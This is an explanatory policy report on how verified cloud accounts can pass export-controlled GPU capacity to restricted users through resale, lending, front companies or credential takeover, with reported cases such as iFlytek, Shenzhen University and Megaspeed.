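# Resale, lending and takeover of verified cloud accounts to reach restricted users

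## What does a cloud provider check at signup, and whom is it meant to keep out?

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting computing power in a provider's data center and using it over the internet. Much of the demand now comes from artificial intelligence, because developers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that are expensive and hard to get. The most powerful GPUs are also subject to US export controls. A company barred from buying them can sometimes rent them instead, so US officials and lawmakers have pressed cloud providers to identify their customers and turn some of them away. The procedure, called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, comes from banking and establishes who a customer is, who owns it and whether the provider may serve it.

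Even when a customer passes such a check honestly, the computing power can still reach a restricted user, meaning a person or company that the rules bar from using the chips or allow to use them only with a license. The approved customer may sell the computing power to others (resale), let an affiliate, partner or acquaintance use the account (lending), or lose control of the account to someone who has stolen or bought the login details (takeover). The provider's records then show an approved customer while somebody else runs the work.

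### From an account to a running job

Renting a few GPUs works much like opening any other online account. The customer registers, accepts the terms, enters a payment method and receives credentials (a password and, usually, digital keys that let its software log in unattended). The customer then chooses a chip type and a region, starts a machine there, connects to it from any location, copies over programs and data, and starts the job. The provider charges by the chip-hour, which is one GPU for one hour.

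Large orders follow a different process. A single computer in a data center, called a node, may hold several GPUs, and linked nodes form a cluster. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, the clusters behind leading models have thousands to tens of thousands of chips. Customers don't order computing on that scale with a credit card. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that the provider may already vet the buyer then to make sure it gets paid. Signup can therefore mean anything from filling in a two-minute form to negotiating for weeks.

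Several companies can be involved between making a chip and running work on it. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells to some buyers directly and to others through server builders, distributors and a scattered network of hardware resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces this chain. The data center owner supplies the building, power and cooling, but sometimes another firm owns the servers. The cloud provider operates the servers and rents out time on them. It may be a large company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out GPUs. A cloud reseller may buy that time and sell it under its own name. The account holder is the person or company that the provider has identified and bills, and the end user is whoever runs work on the chips. The two are often the same. A cloud provider short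 of chips may also hold an account with another cloud provider.

### What the check collects, and what it can establish

For most of the industry's history, no US rule specified how providers should verify customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 article in Issues by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described what providers knew about their customers as "informal awareness" and noted that they had no binding duty to verify anyone. Two rules have begun to change that. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licensed chip exports to China requires the receiving company to use know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access, and a broader rule of November 2026 requires data centers abroad to conduct due diligence on their customers. Neither rule has produced a standard signup form, so the best guide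 to what a check contains is what chip exporters already do and what researchers have proposed for the cloud.

Exporters typically collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and some check the answers against the local business registry. For high-risk sales, they would add the shareholders and their stakes, the directors, the intended use, the location of the equipment and a signed statement ruling out military use. Egan and Heim drew up a similar list for cloud customers that also includes the date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. Under the US definition they cite, a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it.

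The provider then screens the names it has collected against government lists, either itself or with software it subscribes to. Avellar and Grunewald name five sets: the Entity List (foreign parties to whom companies may export controlled items only with a license), the Treasury Department's sanctions lists, and the Denied Persons, Unverified and Military End-User Lists.

Each of these steps proves something fairly narrow. A registry extract shows that a company exists, but the company may be a front, set up or used to hold an account for a party the provider would refuse. A working payment method shows only that someone is paying. Ownership research depends on the quality of corporate records, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that a screening platform with old or incomplete data can miss an owner who hides behind several layers of companies. They rate the effectiveness of thorough KYC as medium.

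The stated purpose is the weakest item. A provider can ask what the chips are for, but Egan and Heim concede that it will struggle to verify the answer. Training a model and running a finished one both take a great deal of computing power, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Comparing the stated purpose with the customer's line of business helps a little. For example, a small biology laboratory that orders an enormous cluster ought to prompt questions. But Avellar and Grunewald give this comparison their lowest rating, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company that would plausibly need that much computing power.

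### Whom the rules restrict

Restricted users are easiest to recognize when they are on a list. To screen against the Entity List, a provider looks up the customer's name, which works as long as the customer gives its real name and the list includes it.

A much larger group of companies is on no list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, defines this group by geography and ownership. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them, and for export-control purposes it includes Hong Kong, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers companies elsewhere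 if their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered in one of those places. It requires a license only where a data center supplies a significant volume of computing power. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to keep remote computing in third countries from undoing the limits on physical chips.

The parent test is the laborious part for a reviewer. Suppose a company registered in Singapore applies for an account, and its address, bank and directors are all in Singapore. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns it, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. None of the three companies is on any list, but the applicant is still restricted because of the company in Shenzhen. A provider that checks ownership only as far as the holding company will miss this. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), written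 before the rule, points out that any control aimed only at Chinese renters requires providers to distinguish them from other renters, which anonymous shell companies exist to make hard.

The Singapore company could instead be independent, with local founders and no Chinese parent. It would then answer every question truthfully and be rightly approved. If it signed a contract three months later to supply the Shenzhen company with most of the GPU time it had rented, the provider's file on it would still be entirely accurate.

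### One account holder at one moment

The Singapore example is possible because a provider examines a company and then issues credentials that let anyone who presents them run work on the provider's machines. The user may be the engineer who opened the account, a contractor, a sister company, a paying customer of the account holder or a thief. Of these, the provider has met at most the engineer.

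Most of this sharing is ordinary business. A firm that runs a chatbot on rented GPUs processes requests from thousands of people whom the provider has never identified, and a university may let dozens of research groups work through one account. Finding unidentified users behind an account therefore proves little. A reviewer needs to know whether one of them is a restricted user with enough of the account's computing capacity to matter, and the information collected at signup can't show this.

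After approval, a company may change owners, take on a new client or have a partner added to the Entity List. Avellar and Grunewald say explicitly that KYC works as a screen before a sale but cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. They are writing about chip exports, where the seller loses sight of the goods on delivery.

A cloud provider sees much more. It knows the type of chip, the number of hours and the layout of the cluster, because it needs these to run the service and bill the customer. It also sees the internet addresses from which users connect, although a virtual private network, a service that relays traffic through another location, can disguise them. Egan and Heim write that confidentiality terms keep providers from looking at activity inside the customer's system, while Tan reports that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, though they have the technical means.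 The provider therefore has good information about how much computing power an account uses, but poor information about who is using it. Issues notes that Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.

Even so, a cloud provider can verify its users continuously and cut them off at any stage, whereas a chip seller can neither see who uses a chip nor take it back once it has left the country. This is Heim and Egan's main argument for treating renting and selling differently in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a comment submitted to BIS. A provider that checks a customer only once does so by choice, since the technology allows repeated checks.

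### The 2023 proposal for KYC at compute providers

An October 2023 paper by Egan and Heim, then at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed in detail the idea of bank-style checks for buyers of computing power. It credited Microsoft's call for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI earlier that year and a 2021 executive order by President Trump. To defend against hackers, the order had told the Commerce Department to make infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify account applicants.

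Besides keeping out Chinese military users, Egan and Heim hoped the scheme would help the government identify who was building the most powerful models, get warning of sudden advances and gain practice in regulating AI. They also offered it as an alternative to a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would cost US providers business and push those customers toward suppliers the US government could not observe. To keep the burden small, they proposed a threshold that only a handful of customers would have crossed, roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

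Their model was the US banking system, where banks must continue to monitor customers and report suspicious activity after an account opens. According to the paper, reporting duties began in 1972, but for over a decade regulators did not enforce them and few banks complied, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also learned to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring.

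Egan and Heim proposed that, after signup, providers watch for customers that buy more than their stated project needs, or whose usage looks like training when they declared something else. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing KYC would lose access.

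In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in an executive order of October 2023. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the threshold and would trigger the warnings after roughly 145 and 230 days. An account holder who resold the time of 1,000 H100s would trigger the first warning after about four years. The running total is therefore a poor way to detect resale, though this is not a flaw in a scheme built to find frontier training runs.

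Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with a single developer spreading its work over many accounts. They proposed that each provider look for customers who are secretly one entity, and that providers share information with each other. US antitrust law may limit such exchanges between competitors, so they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names common to both their lists without revealing the rest. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, a customer whom one provider refuses can still divide its work among several others.

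Resale poses the reverse problem, with one account in good standing and unknown users behind it. Heim and Egan's 2023 paper covers it mostly in passing. They recommend that providers look into "sublessors" of the computing power "where relevant", and a footnote suggests that the government might search the dark web for signs of underhand resale. They also thought officials could spot-check companies, since few customers would be large enough to qualify. The fixed interval they proposed, six months, was for providers to report how much computing power they had contracted to each region of the world, and those totals would not reveal who was using any particular account.

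## How can a verified account end up serving someone who was never checked?

Someone the provider has never checked can gain the use of a properly checked account in five ways: authorized resale, resale without the provider's consent, lending, a front company that holds the account from the start, and takeover with stolen or bought credentials.

The routes differ mainly in who agrees to them. The provider and the account holder both agree to authorized resale, while only the holder agrees to unapproved resale or lending. A front company knows whom it serves, but the provider doesn't. When a thief takes over an account, neither the provider nor the holder has agreed.

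In every case, the holder has accepted the provider's standard contract. For example, the terms of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026), require a valid email address and form of payment to open an account. The customer promises to keep its credentials for internal use and not to resell the services. It is also responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not it authorized the activity. AWS promises not to access the customer's content unless it must to run the service or obey the law.

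These terms still allow some use by outsiders. AWS expects customers to have their own end users, including indirect ones, and holds customers responsible for them. A company may therefore sell a translation app that runs on rented GPUs, but not the GPU time itself. The two businesses can have very similar cloud bills.

The customer also warrants that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a list of restricted parties. A company whose parent company is in Shenzhen but not on a list could truthfully give that warranty, although it would still be bound by its separate promise to obey US export law.

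### Authorized resale

An authorized reseller sets its own price, bills the customer and pays the provider, sometimes through a distributor. The account structure determines who holds the credentials and whose name the provider sees.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets companies group their accounts. A management account receives the bill, and the work runs in member accounts under it. AWS offers resellers two models, and the reseller owns the management account in both. In the end customer account model, the customer accepts AWS's own agreement and the member accounts use the customer's email domain. In the solution provider account model, the reseller's agreement governs the service and every account uses the reseller's email domain.

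AWS has a similar program for resellers that buy through a distributor. Under AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024), the member account carries the customer's full legal name but the distributor's billing and tax details. The customer holds the root credentials, the master login that can change anything in the account. Some distributors can instead give customers access to the distributor's own accounts. Under AWS's *Distribution Seller Program Terms* (2021), those accounts carried the distributor's company name.

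AWS still received some information about the customer in that case. The 2021 terms required distributors to report each account's reseller and the customer's company name, email domain, city and country every month. But the distributor supplied this information, possibly after getting it from the reseller, and the listed fields did not include the customer's owners or parent company. The terms also allowed for resellers that sold through other resellers.

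Registering a resale relationship with AWS takes even less information. Partners use the *CreateRelationship* command, whose required entries include a 12-digit account number, the type of relationship, the business sector and a display name of up to 30 characters. A reviewer can see from the entry that someone is reselling to the account, but has to look up the account itself to find out who the customer is.

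Resellers also differ in how they handle accounts. SoftwareOne, a reseller, requires ownership of the root account, according to its *AWS Account Resale Models*. TD SYNNEX, a distributor, keeps most of its AWS accounts under one shared paying account. Since November 2025, AWS has also let resellers take over the bill for a customer that keeps control of its own management account (AWS, 2025). It is therefore normal for one company to pay the bill for another's work, and this is no reason for suspicion.

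In its Cloud Solution Provider program, Microsoft sells either to a partner that deals with the customer directly or to a distributor that supplies a reseller. Partners may sell only within their own region, and their contracts forbid them to sell to themselves or their affiliates. Since September 2025, Microsoft has required distributors to name an authorized reseller on each new subscription order, according to its *Partner with indirect resellers in the Cloud Solution Provider program*.

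The direct partner or the distributor enters the customer's legal name, address and contact. For customers in two dozen countries, Microsoft's *How to add a new customer record in Partner Center* also requires a company registration number. The list includes Brazil and Thailand but not Indonesia, Malaysia or Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule added chip license requirements for all five countries because of diversion risks.

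Microsoft then verifies the customer's business details itself, usually within three business days. It verifies them again when someone changes the customer's billing information or organization profile, and blocks new purchases until it has finished. This gives Microsoft some information about the customer that doesn't come from the reseller. However, only a change in the record triggers a new verification, so a customer could change owners while keeping its name and address, or let somebody else use its machines, without being checked again.

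A Google reseller opens a subaccount for each customer under its parent billing account. Google asks the reseller to enter the customer's name, domain and address, but the reseller can also create subaccounts first and assign them to customers later. Assigning a customer does not affect the subaccount's permissions or projects, and Google does not notify the customer. Running projects can therefore be billed to a subaccount before the reseller has assigned it to a named customer.

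If the customer later changes its name or domain in its Google settings, the reseller's record doesn't change. Google may then hold two different descriptions of the same customer, which a reviewer can compare.

All three providers know that they are dealing with a reseller and may have vetted it thoroughly, but they learn nothing from this about customers the reseller signs up later.

### Resale without consent

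Suppose a company commits to renting 1,000 GPUs for a year, then loses a contract and needs only 300. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the other 700 will cost about $12.3 million over the year, whether or not anyone uses them. The company could recover some of that money by selling the idle time.

The buyer would pay the company, which would keep paying the provider. The company could keep the main login and create additional users for the buyer. To the provider, this would look like a customer adding staff. The provider would not have agreed to this arrangement. AWS forbids resale in its standard contract, and Google (2019) forbade it in its terms for US government customers.

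The provider's file would still show the right company and owners, and the bills would be paid on time. The billed chip-hours might not change either, because the buyer would be using capacity the company had already reserved. Asking about intended use at signup would not have helped, since the company had no plan to resell then.

### Lending to an affiliate or partner

A verified customer may lend its account without charging for it. For example, a company in Singapore might let engineers from a sister company or a research partner use its cluster and treat the cost as its contribution to a joint project. The company consents to this use and pays the provider. The borrowers get their own logins or share existing ones, so to the provider they look like part of one customer's growing team.

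AWS lets customers give their private keys to agents and subcontractors who work on their behalf, so whether an outside engineer may use the keys depends on whose work the engineer is doing. The login record would look the same whether an engineer in Shenzhen was fixing a fault in the Singapore company's model or training a model for a Shenzhen employer.

A signup check doesn't prevent an account holder from lending the account, because it only traces who owns the holder. It could easily miss a subsidiary, sister company or joint-venture partner in Shenzhen, and the holder might not start working with any of them until after the check.

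### A front company that holds the account from the start

When a restricted user works through a front company, the deception already exists at signup, so a good check has its best chance of stopping it. The provider's file lists a real company with a real director. That company pays the provider and officially holds the credentials, but the restricted user supplies the money, perhaps as an investment or a service fee, and the restricted user's engineers have working logins.

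Whether the provider discovers the arrangement depends on how the two companies are connected. If the restricted user owns the front company, an ownership search may reveal the connection, and Heim and Egan recommended identifying key personnel as well. But if the companies are connected only by a contract or a private understanding, even a flawless ownership search won't reveal that.

A front company without an ownership link is hard to tell apart from a company that resells without consent. The most useful difference is that an ordinary company has its own staff, products and customers, while a front company may have little besides the account.

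### Takeover with stolen or bought credentials

Someone who steals credentials uses the account without the holder's consent and leaves the holder with the bill. Both may be able to log in for a time. The provider's records still show the legitimate customer, whose identity was never in doubt, so a more thorough signup check would not have helped.

Theft is a poor way to get a lot of computing power for long. A thief who ran 64 GPUs at $2 an hour each would add about $3,000 a day to the customer's bill. AWS normally bills monthly, so an attentive customer should notice by the next invoice, after at most about $92,000 of use. Very large clusters are even harder to steal. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiating with the provider.

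A reseller's credentials can be more valuable to a thief than a single customer's. Under one AWS setting, a distributor fully controls what its customers' accounts can do, so someone who steals the distributor's login may gain power over many accounts. The 2021 distribution terms required distributors to protect their management accounts with multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, but resellers only had to encourage their customers to do the same.

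When the account holder has sold the credentials, no victim will complain about the bill, because the buyer can reimburse the holder or put in new payment details. AWS forbids selling credentials or transferring the agreement without its consent. If a sale happens anyway, the provider may keep a verified company on file long after that company has stopped using the account.

### What a neocloud adds

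In the resale programs of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the customer's work runs in the provider's own account system, even if the account is in the reseller's name. A neocloud can add its own account system on top of the provider's. It may rent several thousand GPUs from a larger provider under one contract, install its own management software and sell access to parts of the cluster to customers who register on its website.

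The neocloud gives those customers their logins, and only its database shows which machines each customer used and when. The first provider has one account, in the neocloud's name, and one bill for the whole cluster. Little public documentation of such arrangements exists, but this separation of records means the first provider can't tell from its own records who is using its machines.

Suppose the neocloud rents 8,000 GPUs and a restricted user obtains 400 of them. Normal changes in other customers' demand could easily hide that 5% share of the cluster. If the neocloud pays a flat rate, its bill won't change either. The first provider may see internet traffic entering and leaving the cluster, but it needs the neocloud's records to match that traffic to a customer. If one of those customers is itself a reseller, the neocloud in turn needs the reseller's records to identify the user.

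Before the November 2026 rule, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned data center operators in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* that restricted users might be present indirectly, through tenants or sub-tenants. It advised them to treat an intermediary's refusal to provide information as a potential red flag, a circumstance that calls for further inquiry before a deal goes ahead.

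### An invented example with three layers

A US provider runs a data center in Malaysia. An authorized reseller in Singapore rents 2,048 GPUs there on behalf of a dozen customers. One customer, a Singapore company with nine employees, takes 512 of the GPUs and says it needs them for drug discovery. Its local founder owns all the shares. But it is a front company, and engineers at an AI developer in Shenzhen do all the work on the GPUs under a private contract.

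The account is in the front company's name. The reseller can see how much computing power the account uses and what it costs, but not who logs in.

Running continuously, 512 GPUs use 368,640 chip-hours in 30 days. The developer pays the front company $3.00 per chip-hour, the front company pays the reseller $2.60, and the reseller pays the provider $2.20. About $1.11 million leaves Shenzhen each month, of which $958,000 reaches the reseller and $811,000 reaches the provider. The provider sees only a payment from a reseller it has vetted, while the reseller sees only one from a local customer.

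| Fact | Provider | Reseller | Front company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip and hours used | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Front company's name and country | Knows from the account | Knows from its own check | Knows |
| Front company's owner and number of employees | Doesn't know unless it asks | Knows | Knows |
| Number of people logging in, and from which internet addresses | Knows, though users can disguise their location | Doesn't know | Can find out |
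| Source of the front company's money | Doesn't know | Doesn't know unless it asks | Knows |
| Contract with the Shenzhen developer | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows |

The stated purpose is the only false item in either the provider's or the reseller's file. No one has all the evidence against the front company. Suppose the provider's logs show 40 people using the account, but the customer has nine employees. Either number is normal for a cluster of this size, so only someone who compares them would notice the mismatch.

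If the reseller had used an account in its own name, the provider would have had to rely on the reseller's reports to learn the front company's name. If the reseller had also been a neocloud with its own login system, the provider might not have seen the 40 separate users either.

### Which traces each route leaves

Every route leaves some traces, but each of them can also have an innocent explanation.

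| Route | Traces in the provider's records | Traces held by others | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized resale | A link to a reseller; customer details that conflict or are missing | The reseller's customer file and invoices | Clerical errors or an outdated record |
| Resale without consent | New, unrelated groups of users; more use than the holder's business seems to need | Advertisements, contracts and payments from buyers | A growing company, or an app with many customers |
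| Lending | Logins from another company's network or email domain | Partnership agreements and staff records | Contractors or employees working abroad |
| Front company | A large order from a small or new company; contact or payment details shared with other accounts | Bank records, company registries and the contract with the real user | A well-funded startup |
| Takeover | Sudden changes in login location, region or chip type; new contact or payment details; a disputed bill | The holder's own logs, or evidence that the credentials were for sale | A new project or a new administrator |
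| Neocloud in between | One large customer with mixed or unexplained traffic | The neocloud's customer list, login records and bills | The neocloud's ordinary business |

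## What is known about Chinese firms reaching restricted US chips through clouds?

Reporters and US officials have named about ten Chinese companies, universities and laboratories that rented, tried to rent, or are accused of renting restricted US chips or AI services. As far as the public evidence shows, the remote use itself was legal, so most of these users had little reason to hide. Until the rule of November 2026, US export controls covered the shipment or transfer of chips, software and technology, and an engineer in Shenzhen who logged in to a machine in Osaka received none of these.

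### iFlytek and SenseTime, 2023

In March 2023 the Financial Times reported, citing iFlytek employees, that the Chinese voice recognition company was renting time on Nvidia A100s. By then, companies needed a US license to sell A100s to China, and iFlytek had been on the Entity List since 2019. One engineer said the company rented chips and equipment for long periods, which was effectively the same as owning them. The export controls did not cover the rental because the chips stayed in other companies' clusters.

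The same report covered SenseTime, a facial recognition company that had been added to the Entity List at the same time. Three senior employees said it had used intermediaries to buy banned components. SenseTime told the newspaper it complied with trade law.

Only iFlytek's case involves renting, though people often mention it alongside SenseTime's. According to its employees, SenseTime bought components outright, so no cloud provider was involved. The law also treated the two cases differently. A supplier that knowingly shipped controlled chips to a company on the Entity List without a license would have broken US rules even in 2023.

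### The Reuters tender review, August 2024

Chinese public institutions publish notices of what they want to buy and, later, who won the order. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), a Reuters article from August 2024, reported on more than 50 such documents from the previous year. At least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named AWS as the provider, and all four dealt with it through Chinese intermediary companies.

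In the clearest case, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an AWS account with access to servers running A100 and H100 chips, according to a March 2024 document. It used an intermediary, Yunda Technology, for a project the document did not specify. Neither the university nor Yunda responded to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment.

The university's $28,000 purchase was small. At $2 per GPU-hour, the illustrative price used earlier, it would cover 14,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for about ten weeks. The university probably got less, because Amazon's list prices were higher in 2024. A research group could use that much computing time to adapt an existing model, but not to train a leading one.

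Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, wrote in April that it intended to spend 184,000 yuan (about $25,800) on AWS. It was developing a language model, GeoGPT, and could not get enough computing power from Alibaba, its Chinese supplier. A spokesperson later said the lab had not made the purchase. Reuters could not establish whether it had.

The largest order came from a University of Science and Technology of China institute in Suzhou, which asked in March to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. That many chips could supply Shenzhen University's 14,000 chip-hours in three and a half hours. A company called Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management won the order in April, but the notice did not name the cloud provider, and Reuters could not identify it. The servers may not have belonged to a foreign cloud, since Chinese companies could legally import A100s before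 the controls began in 2022.

In May 2024, a month after that notice, the US government added the university to the Entity List. It cited the university's acquisition of US technology for quantum computing that could help China's military and its involvement in China's nuclear program. A supplier that checked the list only when it took the order would not have found the university's name.

Sichuan University paid for the output of OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud rather than for the use of chips. It ordered 40 million tokens, the units in which providers meter the text a model processes, and a local company supplied them. The university had no control over the chips that ran the models, so the purchase is weak evidence about access to GPUs. Microsoft did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI said that it does not support its own services in China and that Microsoft's policies govern the version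 on Microsoft's cloud.

AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. Reuters wrote that providing access to the chips through a cloud did not violate US regulations. After Reuters contacted Amazon, the company added notes to dozens of posts on its Chinese-language channels saying that some services were not available in its China regions. It also removed several promotional posts without giving a reason.

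The review is strong evidence of demand, because the buyers described their own purchases in official documents, but weaker evidence of use. It counts 11 entities that sought access, and at least one of them says it never bought anything.

Baptista and colleagues also do not report how Yunda gave Shenzhen University access to AWS, or whose name was on the account. Yunda may have been an authorized reseller that reported the university's name to AWS, or it may have opened an account for itself and passed on the login. If it was an authorized reseller and reported the name, AWS knew who the end user was, and the case involved no failure of identification.

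### Larger rentals outside China

Chinese technology companies have rented chips on a much larger scale, mostly in data centers abroad. In June 2024 The Information, a US technology news site, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. The deal involved no intermediary, and Oracle knew who its customer was and was free to serve it.

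INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai, used a longer chain of companies, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Aivres, a server maker based in the US, sold 32 server racks to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, for about $100 million. The racks held about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Indosat had arranged to sell the computing power to INF Tech. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

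Aivres is an affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a later Financial Times investigation, explains that Aivres could keep buying from Nvidia because the US left it off the Entity List when it added Inspur in March 2023. The chain therefore began with an affiliate of one Chinese company and ended with another Chinese company as the user. The registered buyer between them was Indosat, and a check on it would have found a genuine Indonesian telecom company.

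In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had gained access to Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved into data centers from marketing services. Datasection had about 15,000 of the chips near Osaka. Tencent had contracted for much of this capacity through a third party, in deals worth more than $1.2 billion. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud.

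These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, although server sales and data center contracts of this size also leave commercial records. The reports describe commercial rentals in which the supplier, or at least the company that arranged the deal, knew who the user was. None of the rentals depended on deceiving a provider at signup.

### Moonshot AI and Thailand, 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI brought out a model called Kimi K3, whose benchmark results came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a top White House official then accused Moonshot in a post of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of reaching the same chips remotely through a party in Thailand, which the official did not name.

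The post combined a claim about obtaining restricted chips without a license, which would have been illegal, with a claim about using them remotely, which was still legal. Stanciuc reports that renting Nvidia chips by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia was still legal that August. The claim about remote use is also hard for outsiders to check, because without the supplier's name they have no contract or company to examine. Stanciuc, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department.

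A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began a review of Chinese companies' access to Nvidia hardware overseas. It set out to list the countries where black markets moved chips physically into China and, separately, the countries hosting chips that Chinese companies used remotely. The bureau was still compiling the second list in August 2026, more than three years after the iFlytek report, which suggests that the US government did not know the full extent of the rentals either.

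### Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with subsidiaries in Southeast Asia, bought Nvidia servers and rented out computing power. It has become the most closely examined company in this field because of its rental business with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, and a separate allegation that chips it acquired went to China.

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, Bloomberg and The Straits Times, reports that Apex was set up in July 2023. Its immediate parent is a Cayman Islands holding company, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba. This ownership chain resembles that of the invented Singapore company in the first section, but Apex hid very little. Its registered address is a building that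 Alibaba uses, and journalists traced its ownership through corporate records.

Bloomberg found a services agreement between Apex and Megaspeed from January 2024 and a prepayment of up to about $474 million that June. The contract did not state its purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg it was for renting AI computing capacity. At $2 per GPU-hour, $474 million would rent about 27,000 GPUs for a year. A source told Reuters that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

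*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the largest published figure, about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed computing deals over 2024 and 2025, based on internal records that Reuters reviewed. That total covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, including about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. It can count the same money more than once, so it doesn't measure how much computing power Alibaba rented. For example, if Apex paid a $100 million deposit, Megaspeed's Singapore company signed a $100 million contract with its Malaysian subsidiary, and the subsidiary spent the money on servers, the records would show $300 million in deals for $100 million worth of machines.

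The same records include agreements with Apex for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

When Apex signed these agreements, Alibaba could legally rent the machines, but buying them would have required a license. According to BIS, the controls already in force required a license to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever that company was located. Apex did receive collateral for its advance payments, including IT and networking equipment pledged in an agreement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If Speedmatrix had defaulted, Apex might have had a claim to machines that nobody could have delivered to it without a license. The iFlytek engineer's remark that a long rental was as good as ownership is even more apt when the renter finances the hardware and holds it as collateral.

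### The smuggling allegations against Megaspeed

The Financial Times published an investigation of Megaspeed on November 21, 2026, based on corporate filings and accounts from about a dozen people. According to 정's summary, Speedmatrix imported goods declared at $4.6 billion from Aivres in the year from December 2024, and sources said that a considerable share of the chips went on to China. The newspaper also reported that a senior figure at Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the US has sanctioned as a criminal organization, had played a part. Prince Group denied involvement in smuggling.

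Bloomberg separately estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed had acquired about $4.6 billion in Nvidia equipment. The two figures support each other but can't be added together, because they probably cover many of the same shipments. Both measure imports into Southeast Asia and don't show where the chips went next.

The investigation also describes how a buyer could pass a supplier's check. Nvidia asked large buyers for at least three years of company records and for evidence that most of their executives and owners were not Chinese nationals. According to the Financial Times, Chinese companies used entities abroad to get through such reviews, and Megaspeed had grown out of the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. A company built on an older one can have years of records even if its business is new. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*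 (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. That investment is a reason to ask who controls the company now, but it does not establish who does.

The official account is shorter. On November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement on the case, explaining that they do not usually comment on open investigations. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) sets out the timeline it gave:

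- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents working with Singaporean police inspected the company on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
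- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

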